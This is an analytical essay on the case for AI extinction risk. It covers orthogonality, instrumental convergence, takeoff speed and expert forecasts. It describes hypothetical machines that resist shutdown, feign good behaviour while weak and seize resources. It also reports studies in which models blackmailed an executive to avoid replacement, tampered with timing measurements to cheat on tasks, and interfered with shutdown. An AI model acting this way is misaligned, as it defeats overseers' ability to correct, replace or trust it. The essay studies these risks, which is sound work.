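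The main support for the thesis is Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. Yudkowsky argued that people find this hard to accept because every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was human, so they predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. Old science-fiction magazines, for example, showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that a giant insect would find women attractive. He suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

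He also warned against inferring what a machine would do just from what it could do. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary futurist who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. It is the same mistake to conclude that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity just because it could, and Premise 4 is supposed to supply the missing reason.

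### Useful means to almost any end

Omohundro illustrated his version with a chess robot in a talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he predicts that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The robot can't play chess if it is off, so any plan that keeps it running scores higher by its own standard. If somebody changes its goal, its future self will play less chess, so it has a reason to prevent that too. With more time, energy, space and matter, it could play more games or play them better.

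Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and defined them as those "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought it was hopeless to counteract them one at a time, since an intelligent machine would treat each restriction as another problem to solve. He also expected self-improving machines to become more consistent by examining their own designs and removing flaws such as circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and never be better off. A machine without such flaws would behave as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and always chose the action with the highest expected score.

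Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, without feeling any urge to do so. Bostrom listed five goals that would be useful to most agents: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources.

Bostrom attached more conditions to the list than later summaries usually mention. A program that can copy itself need not protect any particular copy. Extra intelligence is useful only if it is worth the resources it uses. His example is the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Most importantly, he admitted that the presence of other powerful machines would complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understood. His most dramatic predictions,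 such as self-copying spacecraft that spread through the universe in search of material, are about a machine with no serious rivals.

### Why the goal would be wrong

None of this would matter if designers could give the machine exactly the right goal. Yudkowsky described two ways they could fail. In a technical failure, the designers want the right thing, but their program does not work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, the program works as intended, but the designers wanted the wrong thing.

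Sotala and Yampolskiy collected examples of goals that sound good but turn out badly. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. Giving a machine most human values may not be enough either. Yudkowsky imagined one that respects every human value except novelty, and fills the solar system with minds that keep reliving the same excellent experience. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrowed a comparison with the law, which also fails to capture in writing everything that people mean by murder, and which works because judges supply the missing common sense.

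Small versions of the problem have turned up in real programs. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated gardener for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. It did what the reward favoured, but the designers had written the wrong reward. Another program learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a game with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its reward was fine, but it had learned a goal that matched the reward only when keys were scarce.

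### From one sum to the solar system

In 2002 Bostrom described, in a single sentence, a machine that destroys the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. He attributed this to the designers mistakenly making a subgoal the machine's supreme goal. The later papers make it possible to fill in the steps between that mistake and the destruction.

In one hypothetical case, someone asks a very capable machine whether a mathematical conjecture is true. The person cares about many other things, but answering the question is the machine's only final goal, so human life counts for nothing in its plans. Its skill at mathematics doesn't correct this. More computing power would raise the chance of a correct answer, so the machine looks for more hardware. Anyone who noticed might switch it off, which would lower that chance, so while it is weak it has a reason to behave as its owners would like.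 Eventually it has better technology than they do and no longer needs their cooperation. It converts the planets into computers, and the person who asked the question dies because their body, food and air are also usable matter.

A machine might not stop once it has achieved its goal. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom describes a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine has no other goal, a tiny gain is better than none, and it can go on acquiring resources for further checks indefinitely.

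As the footnote also shows, the story applies only if the machine gives up nothing it values to get the extra resources. A machine that stopped at 99 per cent certainty, or whose goal included a small penalty for disturbing its surroundings, might leave the planets alone. The example therefore depends on a designer who forgets to include any such limit and a machine that pursues tiny gains without end.

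### Would real intelligence bring morality or good sense?

A common reply is that anything so intelligent would know better, by which some people mean that it would work out right from wrong and act accordingly. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts and whether understanding them would be enough to make anyone act. Bostrom tried to avoid this dispute by arguing that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life around this preference.

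This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. If intelligence just means skill at reaching goals, it is hardly surprising that intelligence can serve any goal. It is less clear that a machine could have enough of this skill to outwit humanity while lacking everything else that goes with intelligence in people. A later defence of the thesis, *Arguing orthogonality published form*, tries to address this doubt by arguing for a narrower claim, that if people can build human-level machines at all, they can build them with a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence people could build directly or indirectly. Even some sceptics conceded this point. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which premise he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

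The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. If the reason is that cooperation benefits them, Bostrom's answer is that the benefit may end. A machine that calculates pi could treat people well for years while it needed them, but would turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

Other critics appeal to common sense more than morality. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* considers an AI that makes everyone happy by rewiring their brains and supplying them with dopamine. It questions whether a machine that did this should count as superintelligent, since a person who proposed it would be thought insane. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objected to scenarios in which a machine is clever enough to rearrange the world but can't understand a simple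 request.

The standard reply is that the machine may understand the request perfectly well but act on that understanding only if its goal gives it a reason to, and a goal of obeying the literal instruction does not. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a commentary on Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", repeats Yudkowsky's point that building software that does what people mean is a major technical challenge. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the problem will solve itself, but it is weaker against the idea that engineers could solve it, because a machine that understands what people mean already has much of what a solution requires.

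### Does someone have to build in a will to survive?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people seek survival and dominance because evolution gave them those instincts, whereas machines did not evolve. Pinker had similarly said that being clever is different from wanting something. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but Pinker found it reassuring. Sotala and Yampolskiy found earlier versions of the objection, including one by a writer named Jenkins, who thought a machine would act against people only if somebody programmed it to value itself above them.

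Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, made the same point about chess and reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, while adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted that it was wrong. People who argue that AI is dangerous are often impatient with critics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers.

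Critics of Omohundro's argument were right about the machines of the time. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a program's goals mean nothing outside the set of possibilities it searches. An ordinary chess program searches only moves on a board, so it cannot prefer a plan that protects its power switch. The argument applies only to systems that can represent the wider world, including themselves and the people who might turn them off, though Omohundro had told the Memphis conference that it covered every system discussed there, once that system was powerful enough.

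The argument that a machine could have reason to avoid shutdown without hating anyone has a mathematical version. Suppose a program can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of nine others. Its goals give each of the ten outcomes a different score. Shutdown gets the highest score in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign the ten scores, so for nine out of ten possible sets of goals the program does better by staying on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues used the same kind of counting to prove much more general theorems about programs that move through a long series of states.

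The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most thorough criticism of this reasoning in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, because most agents have several goals. He could use more money, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument about extinction needs the even stronger claim that many kinds of machine would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not show.

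He also argues that the same counting can lead to the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown outcome with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the program can do nothing except count sheep in many slightly different ways. Most outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the same reasoning predicts that most programs would go there and stay. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy solution. But if it is absurd, because a sensible program would treat all those states as much the same, then counting outcomes is not a good guide to behaviour.

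Thorstad's most damaging point is that nobody picks a machine's goals by shuffling scores. Most people would not rob an old lady at a road crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across. This is because of their upbringing, not luck, and training might do the same for a machine.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles between outcomes, that it can bring about. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the more powerful of two positions, under several precise definitions of "more powerful". But he also proves that many positions cannot be ranked by power.

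Suppose an agent can choose between two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster will choose the first, because it can rule that disaster out. An agent that wants only one particular outcome will choose the second, because the first would give that outcome a probability of just 11 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals therefore cannot say which power it will prefer.

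The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost every goal. Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other good things. Much of the support for premise 4 therefore comes from premise 5. Premise 4 also depends on premise 3, because Thorstad's objection fails if training leaves machines with badly wrong goals.

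### Could one machine overpower everyone?

The economist Robin Hanson disputed premise 5 in a long online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He expected improvements in AI to come from many firms and to spread between them through trade and copying, so no single project would get far enough ahead to take over. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hanson thought the world economy might come to double in months instead of years, but saw this mainly as an economic change like the Industrial Revolution. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a related view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Oxford institute. He proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could do, with no single machine pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

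Yudkowsky thought that such critics underestimated intelligence because the word made them think of professors. The difference between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human being. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun overlook the fact that intelligence produced guns. This shows that a large enough advantage in intelligence would be decisive, but Hanson asked whether one machine would ever have such an advantage over all the others.

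Machines could endanger people even if no single machine dominated the rest. Many people together took the gorillas' forests, and competition among those people did not help the gorillas. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how machines could gradually take over jobs and decisions because they are cheaper and better at them, until people can no longer manage without the machines. They add that making only some of the machines safe is not enough. Still, a gradual loss of control would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, which they do not have in the story of the calculating machine.

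Drexler's alternative also faces a commercial problem. As Tarsney notes, a system that can carry out a complicated plan by itself can replace human labour, which gives companies a strong reason to build one. Companies have since built such systems, although many of them do limited tasks for particular customers, as Drexler expected. Some researchers proposed isolating a dangerous machine from the outside world, but a useful machine has to affect that world somehow.

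### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for extinction is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the whole set of abilities that put people in charge of the planet. Those abilities include thinking about one's own goals and deciding that some of them are not worth pursuing. When they claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to reach a goal.

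Bostrom's supporters can reply by using the narrow sense throughout. Science, engineering, strategy and persuasion are all ways of reaching goals, and a machine that was better than people at all of them would be dangerous enough. It could even think about its goals, but it would have to judge them by the standard it has, which is its present goals. Yudkowsky says he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die.

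This makes the argument valid, but it also makes premise 1 harder to defend. Human intelligence is the only known intelligence that dominates a planet, and people do change their goals. Bostrom mentions couples who decide to have a child because they expect to come to love it for its own sake, although they may not particularly like children at the time. Whether the ability to plan at that level can develop without the habit of reconsidering goals depends on how minds develop, so neither side can settle the question by choosing a definition.

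### What language models have changed

The machines that arrived in the 2020s were not much like the ones in the argument. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of human writing, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of. Nobody writes down its goal as a formula. Yudkowsky had foreseen part of this when he warned that AI might come about through a gradual build-up of working methods, among researchers who did not deeply understand the result and only vaguely expected it to be friendly. But early writers on AI risk did not expect the most capable systems to learn from nearly everything that people had written, including their writing about right and wrong.

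*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to models that learn to imitate human reasoning, because human writing contains values as well as facts and the models pick up both. On this view, a model's values rule out unacceptable means even when the user never mentions them. Thorstad makes a similar case using Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad proposed this to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model available, it refused and explained that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives.

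This is strong evidence against one version of premise 3. Writers in 2008 worried about how anyone could get human values into a machine at all, and ordinary training now instils many of them. The evidence does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what machines are possible. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, shows how easily a model's values can change while its knowledge stays much the same. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. When the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something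 about the sort of character who writes such code, so its values did come from human writing, as the 2026 paper maintains, but they were not the ones its developers had chosen.

Thorstad's test is also limited because it shows what a model writes about an imaginary situation, not what it does during a task. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that recent models had tried to get high scores by cheating. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research problems, or about 30 per cent. In one attempt it had to make a program run faster, but instead interfered with how the time was measured. On a larger and more varied set of tasks the rate was under 1 per cent. The models did not misunderstand what users wanted. When METR asked about this kind of behaviour, their answers disavowed it. The consequences were trivial, but the cheating illustrates the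 distinction Yudkowsky's side had always insisted on between understanding a request and acting on it.

Other experiments tested self-preservation directly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published the same month, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (several of them at the AI company Anthropic) put 16 leading models in charge of email at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced Claude Opus 4's rate to 37 per cent.

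The researchers had designed the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. The figures therefore do not measure how often models would behave like this in an office. But the experiment shows that models can take harmful steps to stay in operation even though, as far as anyone knows, they have no built-in survival instinct. LeCun and Zador had given readers little reason to expect that. It is less clear that the models followed Omohundro's reasoning, since they may have imitated the many stories in their training data in which people use blackmail to keep their jobs.

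A third experiment shows how hard such results are to interpret. Palisade Research, a small group in California, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 runs out of 100, o3 interfered with the shutdown so that it could continue. When it was also told to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that clearly put shutting down ahead of finishing the problems, and the interference stopped completely. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction came first. A machine of the kind Omohundro described would have resisted shutdown even with clearer instructions.

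The failures look different from those in the early papers. Bostrom expected a machine to keep one final goal and protect it from change, whereas a language model's apparent goals can shift with the wording of a request or a few thousand training examples. The calculating machine therefore describes current systems poorly. The shifting also makes these systems harder to predict, since developers cannot rely on good values to stay in place either. Thorstad is right that none of the known failures comes close to the degree of misalignment that the extinction argument requires. Tarsney, who takes the danger more seriously, says it is still unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard to achieve.

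More experiments of this kind may not settle the matter. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine behaves well as long as good behaviour serves its goal, and Tarsney expects the attraction of power to be greatest when nearly absolute power is within reach. If they are right, a machine's good behaviour while it is weak is only limited evidence of what it would do with more power. That is a reasonable warning to developers, but it also protects the argument from most of the evidence that could count against it, because no laboratory can safely test a machine by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

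## How fast, and how soon, did they expect it to happen?

Researchers in the 2010s asked when machines would reach human level and, separately, how long they would then take to go far beyond it. Someone could think that human-level machines were a century away but would become superintelligent within a week, or that they would arrive in ten years and then improve slowly. The fear that one machine might overpower everyone depended mostly on how quickly it could pull ahead, while the date human-level machines would arrive affected how urgent safety work was.

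### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would be better designers still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a reason to expect a series of improvements, but they could shrink until progress almost stops. If the first new machine is 10 per cent better than the last, the next 5 per cent better and the next 2.5 per cent, with the gains continuing to halve, the total improvement never gets much above 21 per cent.

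In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 guide to this part of the book for an online reading group, treats the formula as true by definition, so the speed of improvement depends on how these two quantities change as the machine gets better. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise because a nearly human machine would attract money and would increasingly do the work itself. He used "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement.

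A simplified example shows how much depends on resistance. Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 1 and does all the research on itself, so its effort always equals its ability. Each year its ability rises by its effort divided by the resistance.

If resistance stays at 1, the machine gains 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, so its ability grows exponentially, doubling every year. If resistance rises in step with ability, the extra effort and resistance cancel out, and the machine gains 1 every year. If resistance halves each time ability doubles, each doubling quadruples the yearly gain.

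| Year | Constant resistance | Rising resistance | Falling resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 3,263,442 |

The yearly steps understate the last column. If the machine used each tiny gain immediately instead of waiting for the end of the year, its ability would become infinite after exactly one year. Bostrom's example with falling resistance also grows this way. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Nobody expects a real machine to do that, so something the formula leaves out must slow the growth first.

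Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, raised the case in which resistance rises and complained, a little unfairly, that Bostrom had not mentioned it. Bostrom did expect diminishing returns from several ways of raising intelligence, such as better diets, and eventually from improving computer copies of human brains. But he thought resistance would probably be low for AI at around human level, and concluded that the step to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

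Two of his reasons were that a project could buy much more hardware, and that a machine that could read could quickly absorb everything people had written. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why a project would still have these easy gains left, since it would surely have used them on the way to human level. The objection proved correct, since developers used both heavily while language models were still far below human level at most work.

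### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The speed of takeoff was also central to the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which began on the blog Overcoming Bias and later continued in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have been to the Moon. If each improvement to a brain had been much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed down before it produced human intelligence. He also thought earlier progress was a poor guide because no mind had been able to redesign itself. Scientists can invent better instruments, but they still have the brains they were born with.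 A machine that could rewrite its own program would not have that limit.

He had already explained in his 2006 chapter how slow progress could suddenly give way to fast progress. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. That was enough to double the reaction every two minutes, whereas with an average slightly below 1 it would have died away. The physicists had spent weeks piling up bricks of uranium and graphite, with little effect until the average passed 1.

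Hanson relied on economic history. In an article published that June, he estimated that the world economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since industry took over. His forecast of an economy that doubles in months assumed another speedup of about the same size. In the earlier speedups, though, many people had shared the growth, and no small group had got ahead of the rest of the world by inventing something in private.

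He also asked why other tools that help people make better tools had not caused explosions. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had proposed a programme of self-improving tools in the early 1960s. *Superintelligence 6* gives a similar example. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent better and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast. Google depends on the rest of the world for nearly everything it uses, and Hanson expected an AI project to be just as dependent.

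The obvious answer is that a search engine does not do Google's research, while a sufficiently able AI could do most of an AI company's research. The disagreement was therefore about how soon a project could reach crossover. Hanson thought intelligence was largely an immense stock of particular knowledge and methods, which one small team could not produce alone. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how minds work. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restated the debate as a question about the returns a mind gets from working on its own improvement. It also distinguished a local explosion, inside one project, from one spread across many, and described the whole subject as an open problem.

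Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right so far. The strongest systems needed vast amounts of data and money, and several companies have produced similar ones within months of each other, as Hanson would have expected. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984. The approach that worked was much closer to Yudkowsky's view that a general method could acquire the knowledge itself. Their main disagreement was about what happens when machines do nearly all the research, and no company has reached that point.

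### Chalmers's analysis and Thorstad's objections

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a stricter form. He argued that people will build human-level AI, that if they do, there will be AI more capable than any person, and that if there is, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate decision, prevents it. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, so his argument does not require any of them to happen suddenly.

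Chalmers's argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference between them was relatively small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could not.

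Thorstad makes two good objections to this comparison. The first is that it comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the same returns would continue through many rounds of improvement. The second is that it treats intelligence and skill at design as the same thing, when many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

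Thorstad also argues against the explosion on more general grounds. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth usually stops. His best example is a 1960 paper that found world population was growing faster than exponentially and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. In late 2026, the population is a little over eight billion.

His main argument is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after allowing for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This undermines Bostrom, who used computer progress as a model of falling resistance and assumed that the effort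 behind it had been roughly constant.

But an explosion can still happen as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a version of a standard economic model in which the AI does the research. The AI's efficiency, A, is the amount of work it can do with a given quantity of computing power. A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, where λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

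Suppose doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, but research speeds up by only 70 per cent because they get in each other's way. If the next doubling needs 40 per cent more work than the last, it will still take about 18 per cent less time. If the first doubling took a year and the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than six years. But if each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, it will take longer, and there will be no explosion. Thorstad's figures show that β is well above zero, but they do not show whether λ is larger.

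Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and similar tasks. Whether the gains look linear depends heavily on the measure. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year is therefore multiplying its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord points out more generally that the same progress may be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Thorstad could fairly reply that believers in an intelligence explosion have never agreed on which scale to use.

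His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous but the rest could not be sped up, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Chip factories take years to build, and greater intelligence would not make concrete set in a second. Benthall made a related argument about prediction. A machine can calculate more accurately or more quickly, but accuracy has a limit, and so does the speed of any given hardware. Beyond those limits, the machine needs better hardware or new data, which must come from the outside world.

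In a LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a reader replied that a limit on improvement is not reassuring if it lies far above human level. This correctly answers the claim that improvement must stop somewhere, but not the claim that machines would have to wait for chips and experiments before they reached the limit. Thorstad's argument is strong against a takeoff in hours and against the confidence of some early writers, but much weaker against a large increase in speed over several years.

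### Why speed mattered

People normally make technology safe by learning from accidents. Engineers redesigned aircraft after crashes, and legislators wrote many safety laws after disasters. This works only if early failures are survivable and leave time to act on them. Anyone who expected a machine to go from harmless to unstoppable within days had to conclude that its designers must get its goals right on the first attempt.

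Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a small example of machines acting faster than people can supervise them. Automated trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly, partly because the exchanges could pause trading. The survey also lists three ways a sudden jump might happen: a discovery could let AGI run on far less hardware, AGIs could use fast hardware to design faster hardware, or AGIs could become good enough to improve their own software.

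Ord adds several dangers that would arise even if takeoff took longer than days. Companies might speed up their work on capabilities more than their work on safety. Each new model might be so much stronger than the last that nobody could learn from the mistakes of intermediate models. A lead of a few months over a rival could become a decisive advantage. An AI with bad goals could also corrupt all the successors it helped to build. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about governments, which would have to settle very large questions faster than their institutions can work.

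Thorstad's objections could therefore hold even if progress became too fast for lawmakers to keep up. If AI researchers that never sleep made progress ten times as fast as human researchers, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. This would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, and it is consistent with his bottleneck argument. But a safety law that took three years to pass would come after thirty years' worth of progress.

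### When did experts expect human-level machines?

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the decade's most quoted early survey in 2012 and 2013 and published it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine that equals or outperforms the typical person in most professions. They avoided terms such as AGI because they feared that familiar labels would put some people off.

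They wrote to four groups. Replies came from 43 of the 88 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, 72 of the 111 who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 of the 100 most cited living AI researchers. In total, they received 170 replies to 549 invitations, or 31 per cent, though people who belonged to two groups were counted twice.

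The median answers were a 10 per cent chance of such a machine by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. For machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions, the median estimates were a 10 per cent chance within two years of its arrival and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. So most respondents did not expect anything like the fast takeoff that worried Yudkowsky. The most cited researchers were more doubtful still, with medians of 5 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty.

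On average, respondents gave a 31 per cent probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Some readers have mistaken this figure for the share of respondents who expected a bad outcome. The average was about 35 per cent at the two sets of conferences and about 20 per cent in the two more technical groups.

People who attended the AGI conferences were a small minority of AI researchers, but they supplied 42 per cent of the replies. Most of them were trying to build AGI, and few people who think it is centuries away would try. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, compared with 2048 for the Thessaloniki group and 2050 for each of the others. The headline date of 2040 therefore depended a good deal on who was asked. Nearly half of the AGI group also thought that copying a human brain in software might contribute most to success, but none of the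 most cited researchers chose that method.

Another problem was that the people who replied may not have been representative. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a main speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to answer such a "biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied. The three who answered gave no sign that the rest expected later dates, but three answers were too few to show much either way, as Müller and Bostrom more or less admitted. They said their aim was to measure opinion, and that the results were not well-founded predictions.

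Earlier surveys had the same difficulty. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. In a survey of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, the median date for a machine capable of Nobel-quality research was 2045. The results differ mostly because the conferences attracted different people and the organisers asked different questions, since three years of progress could not account for so large a gap.

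### The record of past predictions

Many readers suspected that experts always say AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with 257 predictions made from the 1950s onwards, which the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them.

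Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts predicted no better than anyone else, was a mistake. They based it on the similarity between the two groups' predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how the person had reached the prediction, and people such as I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

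Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. People working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, other AI researchers in 27 per cent, and people outside AI and futurism in 13 per cent. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years away, compared with 8 per cent of the AGI researchers' predictions. These differences do not show which group is best at forecasting.

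The collection was also far from representative. Muehlhauser (2016), by then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that about 70 per cent of its individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People with a bold date in mind are also more likely to publish a forecast than people who have no idea.

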